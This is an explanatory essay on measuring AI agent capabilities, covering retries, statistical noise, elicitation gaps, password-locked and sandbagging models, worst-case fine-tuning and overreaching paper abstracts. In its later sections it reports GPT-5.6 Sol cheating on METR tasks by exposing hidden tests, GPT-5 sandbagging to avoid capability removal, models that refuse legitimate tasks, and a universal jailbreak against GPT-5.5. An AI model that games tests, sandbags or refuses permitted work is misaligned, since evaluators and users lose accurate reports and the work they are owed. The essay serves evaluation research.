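If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs of a task, there are 45 ways to pick two of those runs. At least one run succeeds in 24 of these pairs, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%. Both runs succeed in 3 pairs, so pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%. The benchmark's score on each measure is the average over all its tasks.

Putting a benchmark's average success rate straight into the formula for a single task is a mistake. Two agents can each average 5% on 100 tasks but gain very different amounts from repeated attempts. An agent with a 5% chance on every task would solve about 64 of them at least once in 20 attempts, while one that always solves the same five tasks and never solves the rest would still solve only five. Real agents fall in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between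 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest.

### The cost of a success

When attempts on a task are independent and cost the same, the expected cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $1,000 on average, which many attackers could afford. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider this figure because a low success rate can still matter when retries are cheap.

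The number of attempts needed varies widely around the average. Half of those who keep trying would succeed within 14 attempts, but a 95% chance of success requires 59. The estimate of p is often imprecise too. If an evaluator saw one success in 20 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.1% to 25%, so the expected number of attempts could be from 4 to about 790.

Attempts are not independent when one changes the conditions for the next. A defender who notices a failed break-in may close the hole or block the account, which makes later attempts harder. A fault in a shared tool can make all the attempts fail. An agent that keeps notes from earlier attempts may improve, in which case the formula underestimates its chances of success.

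The calculation also assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. This is easy when the aim is to open a locked system or write code that must pass known tests, but much harder with a medical diagnosis or a research report. Even with an expert who never makes a mistake, paying $200 to check each $50 attempt raises the expected cost per success from $1,000 to $5,000 at a 5% success rate.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much agents benefit from learning whether their answers are correct. The agents could submit repeatedly within a run. In one condition the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Repeated submission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without on Humanity's Last Exam, and 16 and 13 points on SWE-bench Pro. A score obtained with feedback is a reasonable guide to what an attacker could do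 against a system that shows when an attack has worked, but not to what someone could do with an exam question and no answer key.

They also compared spending a fixed total budget on one long run with splitting it equally across ten shorter runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the share of questions solved at least once from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the share rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. "10 million tokens per task" therefore doesn't fully describe a budget unless the evaluator also says how the tokens were divided among attempts.

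### Ten identical runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary when the same configuration is run repeatedly. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two harnesses and at two temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In each of the 12 configurations, they ran all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times, for 60,000 runs in total.

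The gap Liu and Han cite, 2.2 to 6 points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, comes from this study. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, so a 2-point improvement between two versions, each run once, could easily be noise alone.

Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick its most likely next token, did not remove the variation between runs. Small differences in arithmetic can still change a token, and the agent's later steps then follow from that change. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens before one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Temperature zero can also change how well a model performs. In the nano-agent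 harness, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

The simple formula, which assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent, can be far off. The table compares its values with the measured ones.

| | DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | Devstral-2 in nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| pass@5, measured | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| pass@5 if all tasks were equally hard | 87.9% | 99.4% |
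| pass^5, measured | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| pass^5 if all tasks were equally hard | 0.5% | 10.3% |

Retries helped much less than the formula predicts, and the agents were much more consistent than it predicts, because they solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe their 24.9-point figure inconsistently. In their introduction, it is the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, which would mean between pass@k and pass^k. In their results section, it is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero. The second description must be right, because the table shows a 37.4-point gap between pass@5 and pass^5 for DeepSWE-preview.

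They also calculate how many runs an evaluator needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each configuration needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

runs of the whole benchmark, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. At the median σ of 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes 9 runs and a 1-point difference takes 36.

### Confidence intervals clustered by task

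This calculation covers only the noise between runs on the same 500 tasks. Most readers want to know how an agent would do on similar tasks outside the benchmark, and that estimate also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Running ten different tasks once each gives a much better estimate than running one task ten times.

A clustered confidence interval allows for this by treating each task, not each run, as one observation. The evaluator works out the agent's success rate on each task, p_i, and measures how widely these rates vary around their average p̄. For N tasks, the standard error is

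SE = √[ Σ (p_i − p̄)² / (N × (N − 1)) ]

and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

An invented agent that resembles GPT-5 on METR's tasks attempts 90 tasks six times each. It succeeds every time on 30 tasks, never on another 30, and three times out of six on the rest, so its average is 50%. If the evaluator wrongly treats the 540 runs as independent, the interval is 50% plus or minus 4.2 points. Clustering the runs by task gives plus or minus 8.5 points, which is twice as wide. If the evaluator runs each task 60 times and finds the same pattern, the interval that assumes independence shrinks to plus or minus 1.3 points. The clustered interval stays at plus or minus 8.5 points because there are still only 90 tasks, and narrowing it much would require more tasks.

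To compare two configurations on the same tasks, the evaluator can apply the same formula to the per-task differences in success rate. When tasks come in families, such as SWE-bench's many issues from each of 12 projects, treating each family as one observation may be safer.

METR calculates confidence intervals for time horizons by bootstrapping: it draws many random samples from the data and recalculates the result for each. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the researchers behind the measure wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

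### The scoring rule as part of the result

The score also depends on what counts as a success, which none of these intervals takes into account. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so its headline score could be either 69% or 30%.

When an agent submits several answers, the evaluator has to decide which one counts. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any submission was correct, even when the agent could not tell which. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the solve rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where agents often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They report no drop on SWE-bench Pro, but that can only be true of the last submission, because in their own figures agents gained 13 points after the first.

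Reward hacking makes the choice harder still. According to OpenAI, excluding it cut METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6. METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In some intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

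An agent's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator scores runs in which it cheats. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 70% if the evaluator counts it as success, and 50% (three of six) if the evaluator discards the four cheating runs. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show the same effect on a much larger scale.

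| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its longest tasks, and those tasks had the most influence on the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

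Some ways of scoring runs in which the model cheated are more useful than others. Counting them as failures gives a cautious estimate of what the model did honestly, provided the reviewers caught all the cheating. It may understate what the model could do, because a model that finds a shortcut never shows whether it could have succeeded without one. Discarding the runs probably overstates the model's ability if it tends to cheat on tasks it can't otherwise solve. Counting them as successes gives little information about the model's ability to do software work, though breaking into the scoring system is real evidence of hacking skill.

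METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. A clearer ban on shortcuts might therefore change the time horizon even if the model stayed the same.

### Contamination and broken tasks

Contamination raises a score when the model has seen the tasks or answers in training, or can look them up during the test. On AssistantBench, a web-search test, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent located the benchmark's answers online. They also discarded all their results from one tau-bench harness because its prompt included examples from the test. OpenAI advises evaluators to use private or newly written tasks where they can, and to check whether a model can recite details of a task before starting it.

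Broken tasks usually lower a score. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had hit an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. The obstacles did not cause all of these failures, since some of the agents would have failed anyway. Instructions can also lower a score. AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even though it had found the right information.

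A few broken tasks matter little when models score 40%, but they can decide the result when scores are close to 100%. METR gives the example of a time horizon at 99% reliability. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model could score at most 98%, so its measured 99% time horizon would be zero.

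## The elicitation gap and how it is estimated

A success rate measured in one configuration leaves open how much higher the same model could score with more effort. The elicitation gap puts a number on this. Let c stand for a harness, a budget and a set of safeguards taken together, with c₀ the combination the evaluator tested and C a stated set of plausible combinations. Then

gap = [max over c in C of p(m, c; T, r)] − p(m, c₀; T, r)

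or, in words, the best success rate that any combination in the set would reach, minus the measured rate. If the set allows fine-tuning, the maximum also covers the versions that a stated amount of further training could make from m.

Nobody can observe the first term directly, because even a modest set contains more combinations of prompts, tools and budgets than anyone could run, and an untested one might score higher than all those tested. An evaluator can only report the best rate found so far, which gives a lower bound on the gap.

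Noise can push the estimate the other way. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 harnesses that all have a true success rate of 50%, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, so the evaluator would see a gap of 9 points where none exists. The usual remedy is to choose the harness on one set of tasks and measure its success rate on another.

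The size of the gap also depends on whose options the set describes. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has measured 40% in a competent general harness.

| Who uses the model | What they can change | Best success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | the wording of requests in the standard app | 35% | −5 points |
| Well-funded team | prompts, tools, harness and budget | 55% | 15 points |
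| Someone who can fine-tune the weights | all of these and the weights | 70% | 30 points |

The gap is negative for the casual user because the evaluator's harness was better than the app, so the test overstated the performance that user would get. All three gaps are correct, so a figure for "the elicitation gap" is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which set it refers to.

### METR's guidelines

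In March 2024, METR published example elicitation guidelines for producing a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of that work. METR gives three reasons for aiming higher than the score of the model as supplied. Someone might steal the weights and fine-tune them. If many people use a model, some of them may find better prompts and tools than the evaluator did. An outside evaluator may also suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

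The procedure starts with basic elicitation. The evaluator fine-tunes the model at least enough that it can follow instructions and use tools. The harness must let the model reason before acting, run commands and handle tasks that exceed its context window. If there are several versions of the model or the harness, the evaluator uses whichever performs best.

Next, the evaluator works on a development set, a group of tasks kept separate from the test set. They find the most important causes of failure, fix what they can, and repeat. They can stop once they have dealt with every trivial fault and every other major type of failure, or after dealing with the five most important types if fixing those only reveals new ones.

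This work depends on sorting failures into three types. The examples in the table are invented and concern an agent that repairs software.

| Type | How to recognise it | Invented example | What to do on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | a small fix would work on nearly all tasks | the agent finds the bug, then waits for approval that nobody will give | repair it or count the run as a success |
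| Real | no obvious fix, and unclear whether more work would help | the agent misunderstands how two processes share a file, and every patch repeats the error | leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | an easy fix for this task may harm others | the agent reruns all the tests after every edit, which catches mistakes in small projects but uses up the budget in a large one | repair it, or leave it after a reasonable attempt on the development set |

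METR suggests some practical checks for the approval problem. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct the fault, and the fault should recur, mostly in the same direction. An agent that always waits for approval passes these checks, but one that sometimes asks too much and sometimes too little does not.

The repair rules leave evaluators a lot of choice. Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks. It solves 20, waits for approval on 6, fails 15 for real reasons and runs out of budget on 9 because it tests excessively. Its raw score is 40%. The evaluator removes the waiting habit and reruns those six tasks, and four succeed, raising the score to 48%. METR also lets the evaluator count all six as successes without rerunning them, for 52%. An evaluator who decided to patch over the excessive testing could count those nine tasks as successes too, for 70%.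 All three adjusted scores follow METR's guidelines, so readers need to know which repairs the evaluator made.

The evaluator then checks the results for warning signs. Success rates should fall as tasks get harder. A low rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and occasional success on very hard tasks may come from lucky guesses. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests the evaluator has tuned the harness too closely to the practice tasks.

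METR also treats it as evidence of gaming when a score falls significantly after the evaluator excludes or reruns faulty runs, because a developer who wants a low score could get one by discarding successes. For the same reason, a surprisingly high score isn't enough to exclude a task for memorisation. METR wants specific evidence, such as long verbatim passages from a known solution.

METR also advises trying the whole procedure on a reference model whose abilities are already familiar. Finally, the researchers write a report explaining every test run that got less than the best score. They formally declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they believe any safety margin they used is large enough. They can make the first declaration without ruling out that another team would find a strategy that works if it tried 100. METR suggests checking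 both declarations later, by asking another team to beat the score and by comparing projections with what agents eventually achieve.

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet followed them in a full evaluation or tested whether the three types of failure are distinct.

### What evaluators do now

Recent guidance puts more weight on disclosure. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to say what they did to elicit the result and why that was a credible attempt. If the score is still rising when they reach the limit of what is feasible, they should call it a lower bound. The playbook has no rule like METR's, which lets evaluators count some failed runs as successes. Without that adjustment, scores are easier to interpret as measurements, but readers have to estimate the remaining gap.

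OpenAI also advises outside evaluators on getting the most from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex. This helps evaluators avoid an obviously poor harness, but it also means OpenAI influences how fully the test elicits its own model's capabilities.

Elicitation effort still varies between models in the same study. Starace reports that METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in their time-horizon paper and did less for the others. They treated the published horizons as lower bounds. UK AISI wrote *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* to make such work more rigorous, with the aim of finding the full range of what people could use a model to achieve.

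### Forecasts with low and high elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made an early estimate of the gap in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a simple harness with a command line, Python and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. It solved about 33% of the tasks, while the best public entry known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 62.2%.

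The gap relative to the public harnesses of the time was therefore about 29 points, if both results came from the same snapshot. Anthropic had released two snapshots under that name. The best harnesses also tended to use more computation and include knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug and writing tests, so some of the gain might not carry over to other kinds of work.

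Pimpale and colleagues then used both levels of elicitation to forecast future scores. They fitted one trend relating a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and another relating that rating to its benchmark score. The low forecast used only results from their own harness, and the high forecast added the best public results.

| | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
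|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Date of reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges), January 2026 | 55% | 66% |

On these estimates, better elicitation was equivalent to almost two years of model progress on SWE-bench Verified. The gap on Cybench was much smaller, which Pimpale and colleagues thought was probably because people had put far less effort into improving scores on it. A small gap in public results can therefore reflect a lack of effort, in which case much higher scores may still be possible.

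They thought even the high forecast might be too low, because it didn't allow for models that use computation much better during a task, or for later breakthroughs in harnesses. The two forecasts are now more useful as a record of how much elicitation mattered than as predictions.

### Recovering an ability hidden on purpose

When elicitation fails on an ordinary model, the result is ambiguous because the model might not have the ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using models whose abilities the researchers hid deliberately. In the paper's terms, a model exhibits a capability if it performs well on representative inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A prompt that supplies the skill, such as one containing a French–English dictionary for a translation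 task, doesn't count as reasonable.

A password-locked model possesses a capability but exhibits it only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers made one as follows:

1. Take a fairly capable model, usually fine-tuned to do well on the task, and a much weaker one.
2. Collect the weak model's answers to a set of problems, and good answers to the same kind of problems.
3. Train a copy of the capable model to give good answers when the password is present and to imitate the weak model when it is absent.
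4. Try to recover the ability by fine-tuning, without using the password.
5. Compare the result with the model's score when it does get the password.

If the set C contains only reasonable prompts, the last step gives the researchers a good estimate of the first term in the formula, which ordinary evaluators lack.

The experiments covered programming problems, mathematics, explanations of errors in code, and multiple-choice questions, using models with about 7 billion weights. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Demonstrations from one area also recovered hidden performance in others, sometimes even when each area had its own password.

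Recovery was incomplete when the demonstrations were poor. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often stayed far below their own hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem would be worse for a model whose hidden abilities exceeded those of any available demonstrator.

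Without good demonstrations, an evaluator can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code criticism. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that gave few correct answers to reinforce.

These results probably overstate how easily evaluators could recover abilities in other settings. In a smaller experiment, models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that acquired it through fine-tuning. The main tasks needed only a single response, so they provide little evidence about agents that fail late in a long task. The researchers also hadn't trained the models to resist fine-tuning.

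### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Developers now use fine-tuning to estimate what others could do with a model's published weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers, before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an expert adversary who had strong training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. That assumption defines the set C. They worked on a near-final checkpoint of the larger gpt-oss model and did not publish the resulting weights.

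The first stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero while general ability stayed about the same. The second stage used reinforcement learning on tasks in each field, with web browsing for biology and a command line for hacking challenges.

The fine-tuned model scored substantially higher than the release version on many of the biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On one set of long-form questions, the release version refused every question and scored zero, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

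In cybersecurity, training slightly improved performance on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither version succeeded without hints. Other methods, including training on successful runs by a stronger model, added no more than four points. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses as an agent, such as mishandling tool calls, wasting time on slow commands and giving up too soon.

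METR's guidelines would class some of those weaknesses as spurious, including giving up early with plenty of budget left. Under METR's rules, an evaluator could have fixed them or counted the runs as successes, and the cybersecurity score might have been noticeably higher. But these faults persisted after training on the same type of task, which suggests that some failures that look easy to fix are not. METR had left this kind of question untested.

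Wallace and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned model was on average less capable than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "high" risk level. They noted that a real adversary might do better, because their own training data was small and left out important skills, their harnesses were simple, and they did not try restoring knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. UK AISI has since examined such filtering in open-weight protein models and found that it works but may not withstand fine-tuning.

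They also compared gpt-oss with other developers' open-weight models, but fine-tuned only gpt-oss. The other models' worst-case abilities were probably higher than their measured scores, so the comparison is more likely to overstate than understate how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

### Refusals

Refusals are obvious when they lead to a score of zero, as on the biology questions, but they often affect only part of a test and are then harder to notice.

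Suppose an agent refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 40 of the other 80. Its score is 40% if the evaluator counts refusals as failures and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out. Without the refusals, it could have solved between 40 and 60 tasks. The 50% figure assumes that the refused tasks were about as hard as the rest, which may be wrong if the agent refused the most dangerous and difficult ones. OpenAI recommends reporting the number of samples affected by refusals, which lets readers work out the range.

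Some refusals are unrelated to safety. METR's examples include a model that wrongly claims it can't use the internet, and one that does part of the task and then suggests that someone else finish it. Evaluators who search transcripts only for ethical objections will miss these refusals.

Determined users may also get past refusals. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past its safeguards on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. A low score caused by refusals therefore supports a claim only about how the product behaves with its safeguards under ordinary use.

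### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below one's ability. A language model could do this if a good result conflicted with a goal it was pursuing. Sandbagging lowers the measured rate and so widens the elicitation gap, but unlike an ordinary fault, it may be hard to see in a transcript.

Researchers have produced sandbagging in constructed situations. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better pursue a long-term goal. Apollo also found that goals stated in the system prompt strongly affected how deceptively GPT-5 behaved. The result shows that GPT-5 could sandbag when given a reason, but not that it did so in ordinary capability tests.

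Apollo similarly gave GPT-5.5 information suggesting that high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered 100% of questions correctly in both versions of one test and 99.6% in another. Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples with this incentive and 0% of the comparison samples without it.

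The caveat matters because a model that recognises a test for sandbagging might answer honestly there and still underperform elsewhere. If the 52% applies to the test with 99.6% accuracy, the other 48% of its samples showed no clear suspicion, and accuracy on those would be above 99% even if they included every wrong answer. This only partly answers the concern, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

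METR raised a broader version of the problem in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that ordinary testing before release cannot determine whether this has happened, since an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

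### Detecting sandbagging and removing it

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could detect deliberate sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on some tests. The other three had no such training but were given odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as using too many double negatives. A second team then had 160 person-hours to identify the two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

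The team judged only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two of five right. Its best method was to fine-tune each model on a single correct demonstration of a test task and see how much the score rose. This method exposed one sandbagger and would probably have exposed the other, but the team ran out of time to try it on tasks that involved tools and confirmed the effect only after the game.

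This kind of fine-tuning restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It was less reliable for detecting sandbagging, because one model that was not sandbagging also gained 10 points on a science test and remained under suspicion. Such false alarms are tolerable when the goal is only to get the best score, but not when it is to accuse a developer of hiding a capability.

Training the models to stop refusing cut refusals almost to zero, but scores on most tests went down. Reinforcement learning may also fail if the model avoids the actions that would succeed. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Exploration Hacking* with models they had trained to resist reinforcement learning.

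Both sandbagging models were derived from Llama 3.3 70B and underperformed because they were trained to. A model that sandbagged to protect a goal might reveal this in its reasoning, or it might adapt to each new attempt at elicitation. For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on the same kind of tasks as the test before relying on a low score.

### Revealing a skill or teaching it

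Evaluators can always try another prompt, tool or round of training, so "maximum" elicitation has no natural stopping point. Training may also give a model a skill that it lacked, in which case the higher score is weak evidence about the version the evaluator set out to test.

Taylor and colleagues' results show that the second concern is justified. On a hacking test, the password raised one sandbagger's score by 13 points, but a single demonstration raised it by about 35. The extra 22 points, which went beyond what the first team had hidden, may have come from an ability that the password had not fully brought out or from something the demonstration taught. The explanation is clear on tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves it had been shown. Most models reached nearly 100% after this training, but they had not necessarily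 learned to play.

Evaluators can choose when to stop elicitation by deciding whose abilities the claim is about. Wallace and colleagues could stop at the resources of their assumed adversary, and METR's researchers can stop when they know of no method that would predictably bring a large improvement. Both limits depend partly on judgement, but readers can see them and disagree.

It is harder to tell whether training revealed a skill or taught it, but the amount of training offers a clue. If a model trained on one worked solution improves greatly across thousands of different programming problems, the improvement probably draws on ability the model already had, because one solution contains very little of what those problems require. This reasoning fails when one solution fits every task, as in tic-tac-toe.

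An evaluator might also check whether the improvement spreads to tasks unlike the demonstration, but a broad improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding capabilities. In the auditing game, Llama 3.1 8B, a comparison model that wasn't hiding any, gained 10 points on a reasoning test after one programming demonstration, as much as it gained from a demonstration of the reasoning test itself.

If a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone can fine-tune it, and the resulting danger is the same whether the training revealed a skill or taught it. The distinction does matter for a model available only through an API without fine-tuning, because users can't repeat the training. An evaluator can cover both cases by reporting the best score without changes to the weights separately from the score after a described amount of training.

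### Safety margins for later elicitation

Even a thorough evaluation can use only the methods available at the time. A safety margin allows for better methods that people may discover later. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 60% of a set of tasks, and expects better harnesses and prompts to add up to 15 points before the next evaluation. The developer should then act when the measured score reaches 45%, or earlier if the measurement is imprecise.

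Justifying the 15 points is the difficult part. Past gaps can guide the choice, but they vary by benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts differed by 33 points between low and high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified but by only 11 on Cybench, so a margin based on Cybench's hacking challenges would have been much too small for the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Developers also can't assume that the gap will shrink as models improve, since Starace's harness comparison found no consistent trend of that kind.

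Developers' published explanations of how they account for improvements made after training can be thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 25% for how it accounts for them. That developer refers to a "safety buffer" and says it may test more often, or change the score that triggers an alert, if progress makes the buffer inadequate. The assessment asks which enhancements the buffer covers and what forecasts support its size. It adds that reasoning models need particular attention because users can often improve their performance by using more computation.

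Choosing the margin is harder for open-weight models. A company that serves a model through an API can add safeguards or withdraw access if someone finds a much better harness. A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so the margin has to cover improvements in elicitation for as long as anyone might use the model.

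## Published claims that go beyond the versions tested

Unlike a developer that sets a safety margin, people who read about a result later often don't know which version was tested, because many abstracts present a test of one or two models as a finding about "LLMs" or "AI". This is a class-level claim, meaning one that covers a whole class of systems but rests on tests of particular versions.

### From methods section to headline

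Suppose researchers test whether an agent can match a small company's invoices to its bank records. They use Model M Mini, the cheaper of two models that a developer released on the same day. The study and its coverage are invented.

| Where | Wording | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Methods section | "We ran the March snapshot of M Mini with reasoning off and a command line, for one attempt of up to 30 turns per task." | nothing |
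| Results section | "M Mini completed 26 of 120 tasks (22%)." | snapshot, settings and budget |
| Abstract | "LLM agents completed only 22% of bookkeeping tasks." | the model and the type of task |
| Press release | "AI agents can't keep the books" | the 26 successes |
| Headline | "Accountants' jobs are safe from AI" | any link to what the researchers measured |

The abstract repeats the 22% figure but applies it to agents that the researchers never ran, including any built on the larger Model M. It also describes invoice matching as bookkeeping, which involves many other tasks. The headline omits the figure and makes a forecast about jobs, for which the study has no evidence.

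Each change looks like ordinary shortening, so a claim can go beyond the evidence without anyone acting in bad faith. A policy adviser who reads only the abstract can't tell which versions were tested.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a similar path for an imagined medical study, then measures the gap between what was tested and what the abstract claims across thousands of real papers. It does not trace how readers later cited those papers, so it is unknown how often class-level claims mislead people.

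### Measuring distance from the frontier

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, for terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" and "Claude", and collected 112,303 records dated from January 2022 to April 2026. They then used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to read each title and abstract and keep papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. This left 18,574 papers on medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other subjects. The full text was available for 4,766 of them.

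To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. The scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each paper,

gap = ECI of the best publicly available model on the test date − ECI of the best model the paper tested

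The gap between the tested model and the best one available depends on the tested model's tier and age. Suppose a study tests a small model with an ECI of 128. The developer released a larger model with an ECI of 136 on the same day, and by the time of the test another company has released a model with an ECI of 141. The gap is 13 points, of which 8 come from choosing the lower tier and 5 from newer releases.

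Gringras and Salahshoor count the third part, unreported settings, separately. The index uses each model's best score across settings, so it uses the score with reasoning on even if a paper tested the model with reasoning off. The measured gap therefore leaves out any ability lost through weak elicitation.

The median gap to the frontier was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated, slightly less than the 11.7 points between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6. About 17% of papers had tested the best model available. The gap grew by about 4 points a year while the frontier rose by about 12.5, so researchers were moving to better models but at roughly two-thirds of the frontier's pace.

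Among 4,014 papers that tested a model that had a stronger sibling, the median tier gap between the siblings was 12.63 points. This measures how large the gap is when a stronger sibling exists, not how often one exists. More than half of these papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the stronger sibling. Siblings must have been released within 90 days of each other, and the dates used for these two models are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 is one day earlier, and using it excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54.

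Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model. Among full texts about models that can reason, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. To illustrate how the effects of settings might add up, Gringras and Salahshoor chain together nine downgrades that lower a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Six of the steps are interpolated and the other three also change the model, so the drop does not measure the effect of settings alone.

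### Testing the 10-point gap

The gap depends on when the researchers ran their tests, and only 18.4% of the full texts gave that date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap changes a great deal with this assumption.

| Date of testing | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be the publication date | 14.84 |
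| Assumed to be 180 days earlier | 10.45 |
| Assumed to be 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
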